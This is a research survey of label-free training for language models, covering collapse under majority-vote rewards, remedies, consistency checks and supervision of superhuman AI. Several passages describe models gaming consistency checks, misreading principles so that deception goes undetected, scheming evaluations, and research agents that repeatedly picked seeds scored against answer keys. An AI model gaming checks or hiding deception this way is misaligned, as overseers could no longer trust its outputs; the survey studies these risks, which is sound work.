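*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyzes training on a single question, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model. If each round of training ran to its optimum, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a majority answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, 83% and then 93%. Real updates are smaller but push in the same direction, so the model becomes certain of its initial majority answer, whether or not it is correct.

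Their experiments mostly fit this account. They trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference. On the other three, it changed whether the model's preferred answer was correct.

### Long training runs

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes, using 16 problems per step and 32 solutions to each. They compared this with the same training on correct answers, testing both on competition problems outside the training sets.

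| Training set | Problems | Result of training on majority votes |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, 1983–2023 | 919 | Matched training on correct answers over ten passes |
| MATH | 12,000 | Matched it at first, collapsed after more than two passes |
| DAPO, a harder set | 17,398 | Peaked at 400–600 steps, then collapsed |

At its peak on DAPO, the model had roughly doubled its original accuracy and reached about 75% of the final performance achieved by training on correct answers. One pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps, so accuracy began to fall before the model had seen every problem once. The AIME run looks stable partly because it was short, since ten passes over 919 problems take about 575 steps.

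When accuracy on DAPO collapsed, the agreement reward jumped, and so did the model's distance from its original version. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every question with unrelated text and a boxed 1. Asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, the model wrote "espionage" and then 1, but the correct answer is 8.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on five self-generated rewards, tuning four training settings for each. Nearly every configuration eventually degraded. Even runs with the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. They suspect the cause is a fundamental limit rather than an engineering problem.

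The rewards failed in different ways. Majority voting and self-certainty declined slowly. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution made solutions too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Ten tokens at 90% each have a joint probability of 35%, and twenty have 12%. The two entropy-based rewards, which He and colleagues averaged over tokens, led the model to pad its solutions with repetitive, highly predictable text.

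### Why more questions can make it worse

He and colleagues also varied the number of training problems while keeping the number of steps at 600. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains this with a mathematical model. Some parameters affect the answer to only one question, while others affect all answers, for example by favouring a particular number. With N questions, each question's own parameters get 1/N of the training signal, but the shared parameters get signal from every question. A larger training set therefore gives a shared tendency more time to grow before the individual answers settle.

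In the simplest version, each question has two possible answers and three votes, and different questions start out favouring different answers. If p is the initial probability of the favoured answer, the average push towards it is proportional to

F(p) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

In simulations, the model collapsed to a single answer when the number of questions exceeded roughly

N = 2.6 / (λ² × ln(F_max / F(p))),

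where F_max is the largest value of F, about 0.096, and λ is how strongly the shared parameters affect each question. With λ at 0.1, a value chosen here for illustration, the limit is about 370 questions if p is 60% and about 10,000 if p is 75%. Above 79%, the model never collapses this way. This fits the finding that less confident models collapse sooner.

Ding also tested the idea on a small neural network. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. Predictions made from the network's initial state ranked the runs by risk of collapse but underestimated how often it would happen.

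Wrong votes do little harm if they are unrelated to each other. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared updates from majority votes with updates from correct answers on five models and found that they pointed in the same direction on average. A question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in its answer, so a wrong vote mattered only if many others pushed the same way. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the correct rewards preserved the direction of the update, but reversing the same share by a rule based on solution length did not. Always answering 1 is also a shared error. Training on correct answers still gave better final results, even though the two kinds of update agreed at every point the paper examined.

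### Which remedies helped

Shafayat and colleagues could preserve the peak accuracy by stopping training early. They set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with their correct answers, and found the step where accuracy on them was highest. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at almost the same step.

But this remedy needs the labels that the method is meant to avoid. On a task that people cannot grade, a developer would have to track accuracy on an easier task and assume that accuracy on both peaks at the same time. Shafayat and colleagues' test sets were all competition mathematics, so they provide little evidence for that assumption. Because finding the peak requires labels, Shrivastava and colleagues considered it unfair to report only the peak of their ICM runs.

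He and colleagues propose comparing models by their time to collapse, and they list this measure as needing no correct answers. But they define collapse as fewer than 1% of the rewards matching the true ones, which requires an answer key to check. A developer without labels could still watch for sudden jumps in agreement or for identical answers to unrelated questions. Those signs would have caught the collapse on DAPO, but they are less useful when accuracy declines slowly.

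Freezing the labels was a better label-free remedy. Shafayat and colleagues collected majority votes from the original model once and trained against them throughout. Training was much more stable than with constantly updated votes and performed about as well. With frozen labels, a model that always answers 1 is rewarded only on questions labelled 1. But the original model's mistakes stay in the labels. Shrivastava and colleagues also avoided collapse on their large datasets by generating labels once, but their bootstrapped models gained nothing from the extra data.

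Training on easier questions also delayed the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of DAPO, selecting problems either by the model's accuracy or by how often its most common answer appeared. The second method needs no labels. Neither version collapsed in three passes over the data, and both reached about the same accuracy as training with correct answers on the whole set. The agreement reward quickly settled at around 0.9, so cheating could raise it only slightly. Shafayat and colleagues note that collapse could still happen with more training. This remedy is also least useful on questions the model finds hard, where a substitute for labels would be most valuable.

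Shafayat et al. suspect that a steady supply of new questions keeps pushing the model towards a simple way of agreeing with itself. When they trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model soon settled on its answers, the reward stopped changing it, and accuracy held up. But a small, fixed set doesn't guarantee that the majority answers are right. He et al. trained on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong, and scores on other tests still rose.

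Another approach is to reward rare answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculated how large this bonus must be to prevent collapse. For groups of G solutions, its weight must exceed about 1/ln(G − 1), or 0.37 for 16 solutions, if the algorithm adds the bonus before dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the algorithm adds it afterwards, the weight must be two to three times larger. On MATH-500, the bonus prevented collapse and kept more correct answers among the samples, but it lowered the accuracy of a single attempt. Hwang and Hwang also proved that a method that treats all answers alike cannot correct a wrong majority.

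Ding tried a bonus for variety across questions, which stopped the small network from giving the same answer to everything, but a different shared habit then emerged and accuracy still fell. A few true labels may help more. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) studies which questions are worth labelling and reports that one selection strategy substantially reduced collapse.

### Passing the checks without becoming more accurate

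A model can avoid collapse and still learn only the specific rules it was trained on. The repair system ArbitrageForecaster, for instance, improved on the checks it enforced but not reliably on others. Paleka and colleagues suggest training a model on the repaired forecasts and repeating the process, much as the program AlphaZero learned chess from its own searches. They warn that a model could exploit a consistency metric during training, since forecasts can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

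Training on a check can also ruin it as a test, even if the model learns the rule perfectly. Suppose an event has a true probability of 40%, and a model forecasts 70% that it will happen and 50% that it won't. The total of 120% reveals an error. If training moves the forecasts to 60% and 40%, they pass the check, but both are still wrong by 20 percentage points. The sum of the squared errors has fallen only from 0.10 to 0.08.

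The correlation between consistency and accuracy that Paleka and colleagues found may therefore disappear in models trained to pass their checks. A model with a reason to mislead people could also give false answers that are consistent with each other.

### Held-out and newly generated checks

Developers can keep some checks out of training and use them only for testing. Paleka and colleagues found the limits of ArbitrageForecaster this way. This works less well if developers repeatedly pick the version that does best on the held-out checks, because they are then selecting for models that pass those checks for any reason.

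Held-out checks also cannot detect a forecaster that is coherent but ignorant. Such a forecaster could treat every basic event as an independent coin toss and work out the combinations correctly, giving A and B 50% each, "A and B" 25%, "A or B" 75%, and B given A 50%. These forecasts pass all ten of Paleka and colleagues' checks, but to produce them a model would only have to learn to recognise how questions are related, without learning anything about the events.

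Paleka and colleagues propose two ways to make checks harder to exploit, neither of which they tested. One is to choose checks at random for each question during training, which would let developers cover many rules with little compute. The other is to have a second AI system write checks that it expects the model to fail. A similar search for failures found rare errors in chess engines, so this method might also find inconsistencies that a fixed set of checks would miss.

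Checks generated after training are a fairer test than the old ones because the model cannot have been trained on them. New questions under familiar rules test whether it memorised particular examples, and new kinds of rule test whether it learned to be consistent more generally. If it did learn general consistency, de Finetti's theorem implies that no further check of this kind will find an error in its forecasts, however inaccurate they are. Developers would then need evidence from outside the model, such as the outcomes of some of the events.

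## The place of label-free supervision in plans for overseeing superhuman AI

Researchers propose label-free methods mainly for tasks where evidence from outside the model is poor or missing. How much anyone should rely on them depends on the alternatives, which range from much better checks for some kinds of work to almost none for others.

### Proposed uses

The most developed proposal is to train models without human labels on tasks that people label badly. Wen and colleagues trained an assistant this way from the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet, and Alizadeh and colleagues did something similar for moral judgments. ICM labelled 4,000 examples. A first reward model learned from them and labelled the rest of the data, and a final reward model learned from all of it. The final model's judgments were 71.3% to 75.4% accurate, close to those of a model trained on human labels. The test measured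 agreement with human labels, so it is better evidence for using ICM where such labels are expensive than where they are wrong.

Wen and colleagues also suggest using ICM with a constitution, a written set of principles for how a model should behave. For each principle, ICM would label which of two replies follows it more closely. Developers would then use those labels as in the Claude 4 Sonnet experiment. That experiment came close to testing the idea, using the single short principle that replies should be helpful, harmless and honest.

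A more ambitious use is the example that Canavan and colleagues gave, catching AI systems that break the law unnoticed.

Audits before a model's release also lack an answer key. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, describes the company's audits, in which one AI puts the model under test into a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave, and a second AI judges the result. The author calls this method very imperfect but the best measure of alignment available. It still depends on people being able to read what the models do. Once they can't, the author expects the work to feel like improving a score on "an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". Auditors could then check the judge for consistency, for example by rewording a scenario to see whether the verdict changes.

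*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes another way to help auditors. It adds an "observer" role in which a model answers questions about what it did as an assistant, and training rewards answers that match the assistant's actual behavior. On five tests outside its training, the observer averaged 0.907, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.828 for a monitor that read only the transcripts. The method is not label-free, because the assistant's behavior supplies the labels. The observer still has to generalize to questions that behavior alone cannot settle, such as whether the assistant meant to deceive.

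### What people still have to do

Wen and colleagues expect that their method will still need people to write the constitution and check that the model interprets it as intended. For the checking, they suggest scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge work they could not judge alone, for example by having another AI point out flaws.

Checking the interpretation may be the harder job. Suppose a principle says that replies must not deceive the user, and the model takes it to mean that replies must not appear deceptive. The two readings give different labels only for deceptions that people cannot spot, so people who checked only the cases they understood would conclude that the model had read the principle correctly.

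Canavan and colleagues warn that a failure of this kind could go unnoticed until it became catastrophic. They recommend testing on datasets that contain the difficulties expected in the intended use, and caution that success on their own datasets would not guarantee success elsewhere. They did not study AI systems that deliberately interfere with the method.

Label-free methods also depend, less visibly, on the human knowledge already in a pretrained model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* ranks training methods by which parts still need continuing human input, and it does not count this knowledge. By that standard ICM needs very little from people, although the concept of helpfulness it relies on still comes from what people have written.

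### Mathematics, where a machine can check the work

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. No person could check that many lines, but a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. The communities confirmed four things:

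1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs accepted it, including two that come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

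*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein is also writing a guide to the proof for human readers. After two days the draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove outright. Mathematicians could therefore be sure the proof was correct long before they understood it.

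Agreement among checking programs written by different people played a part, much as in the compiler comparisons described earlier. Nobody needed to check whether Claude's answers were consistent with each other or whether other models agreed with them.

Machine checking still requires human judgment. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, explains which tests AI-generated Lean code must pass before anyone relies on it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. In about 38 of the papers with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

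With both Lean and ICM, people have to make sure that the written goal matches what they mean. This is much easier in Lean, because a formal statement has a fixed meaning and experts can vet it once. With ICM, the meaning of "more harmless" depends on how the base model interprets it, and people can only look for misinterpretations example by example.

### Tasks with no such checker

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy otherwise. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can see whether a photo contains a bus even if they can't define one precisely. The difficult ones are those on which human judgment is systematically wrong.

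Their main example is deciding whether a new AI system is safe to deploy. Researchers can't safely give the system a chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the real system. Physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible "aether" until experiments corrected them. In AI safety, a similar mistake might be corrected only after a dangerous system has been deployed.

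*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) names diplomacy and moral philosophy as further examples of work that nobody can verify objectively. According to *Alignment is not solved*, Anthropic spent much of 2025 on hard tasks of this kind and made little progress. The author's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the company has labels don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques add little there. If so, results on tasks where researchers can measure progress may be a poor guide to results on the tasks that matter.

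### What each source of supervision assumes

Every way of supervising a model on such tasks depends on something that developers can't fully check.

| Source of supervision | What it assumes | What happens if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free signals | The intended concept is the one most prominent in the model | The labels coherently follow another concept |
| AI-assisted human judgment | People can judge each part of a problem and combine the results | Wrong judgments on parts, or too much confidence in the total |
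| Generalization from easy problems | What the model learns on easy problems carries over to hard ones | Good results on easy problems hide bad ones on hard problems |
| Weak human labels | The model learns what the labellers meant and not their mistakes | The model copies the mistakes |
| Machine verification | Someone has stated the goal exactly, and the checker is sound | A valid proof of the wrong statement |

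AI-assisted judgment usually means dividing a hard question into easier ones. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue until a person has to settle only one disputed point. This helps only if people judge the parts better than the whole, and Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the parts will still be matters of judgment on which experts disagree.

They object that nobody can measure generalization on a task without being able to grade it. A developer might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it learns to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the training won't help, and the developer won't be able to tell from good scores.

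Sometimes people can judge a model's work but can't keep up with the volume. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* proposes pausing training to collect written comments from experts, then updating the reward model to reflect them. Reward models trained only on the experts' numerical scores were much less robust. When experts can still judge the work, their comments provide outside information that no label-free method has.

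### Combining the signals

These assumptions differ, so one source of supervision might correct another. The most successful test of a combination comes from Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. A small model stood in for human supervisors and labelled which of two chat replies was better, and a larger model learned from its labels. The measure of success was the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

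(larger model's score − small model's score) / (score with correct labels − small model's score).

If the small model scored 60% and training on correct labels gave 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods, and the best recovered 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for a combined 800 hours. One of their methods recovered 93% by combining weak labels with coherence:

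1. Train CCS probes on the larger model's activations and keep the one with the lowest loss. As the end of the scale that means "better", choose the one that agrees with most of the weak labels.
2. Select training examples mostly from those on which the probe and the weak labels agree, and fine-tune the larger model on them.
3. Try small random changes to the model, and move it towards the ones that make its predictions more confident and less dependent on the order of the two replies.
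4. Repeat all this from 16 random starting points and average the predictions.

Let p be the probability that the model gives to the first reply being better, and p′ the same probability after the replies swap places. The score in step 3 is

(1 − |p − (1 − p′)|) × |2p − 1|.

A model scores 0.8 if it gives the first-listed reply a 90% chance of being better before the two replies are swapped and the new first-listed reply a 10% chance afterward. A model that gives 90% to whichever reply comes first scores only 0.16. But a model that is 90% sure the worse reply is better, in both orders, also scores 0.8, so the weak labels have to indicate which reply is better.

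The 93% is probably too high, and coherence doesn't explain all of it. The agents could submit unlimited predictions to a server that scored them against the correct answers, and some repeatedly picked the random starting points that happened to score best. Another of their methods, which used no coherence signal and trained first on the labels the small model was surest of, recovered 68%. The search also relied on scores computed from correct answers, which developers would not have for a superhuman task.

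The results carried over only partly to other settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on programming. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried a different method on Claude Sonnet 4, combining weak labels with the base model's own preferences, and gained half a point, which could be chance. They found the base model's preferences too weak to correct the labels, but suspect that a better way of asking for them might help.

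One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and used it instead of the small model's labels. Anthropic disqualified this as a trick, though other researchers use the same majority vote as a training signal.

Canavan and colleagues are among the doubters, because the combinations of easy labels and label-free signals they tested did not work reliably. Bowkis and colleagues worry more generally that people will misjudge how much the pieces of evidence depend on each other. They imagine ten research papers that each suggest a new AI system is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden goal. Suppose the chance of scheming was 50% beforehand, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the papers share a false assumption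 that makes them all worthless as evidence, the chance of scheming is about 5%, fifty times higher.

A reader's comment on *Alignment is not solved* applies the same worry to research done by AI. The reader argues that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that this fails if one model, or a few closely related ones, does most of the research. Label-free signals are especially vulnerable to this problem when they come from the model under examination. A probe, a vote among samples and a set of coherent labels can all reflect the same mistaken belief, so they may not be three independent pieces of evidence.

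Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing combined methods by having non-experts use them on questions that only experts can answer, then checking the results against the experts' answers. Another option is to use research problems that people solved after the model's training data ended. Both kinds of test can show whether a method helps people go beyond their own knowledge, but not whether it works beyond what the best human experts already know.
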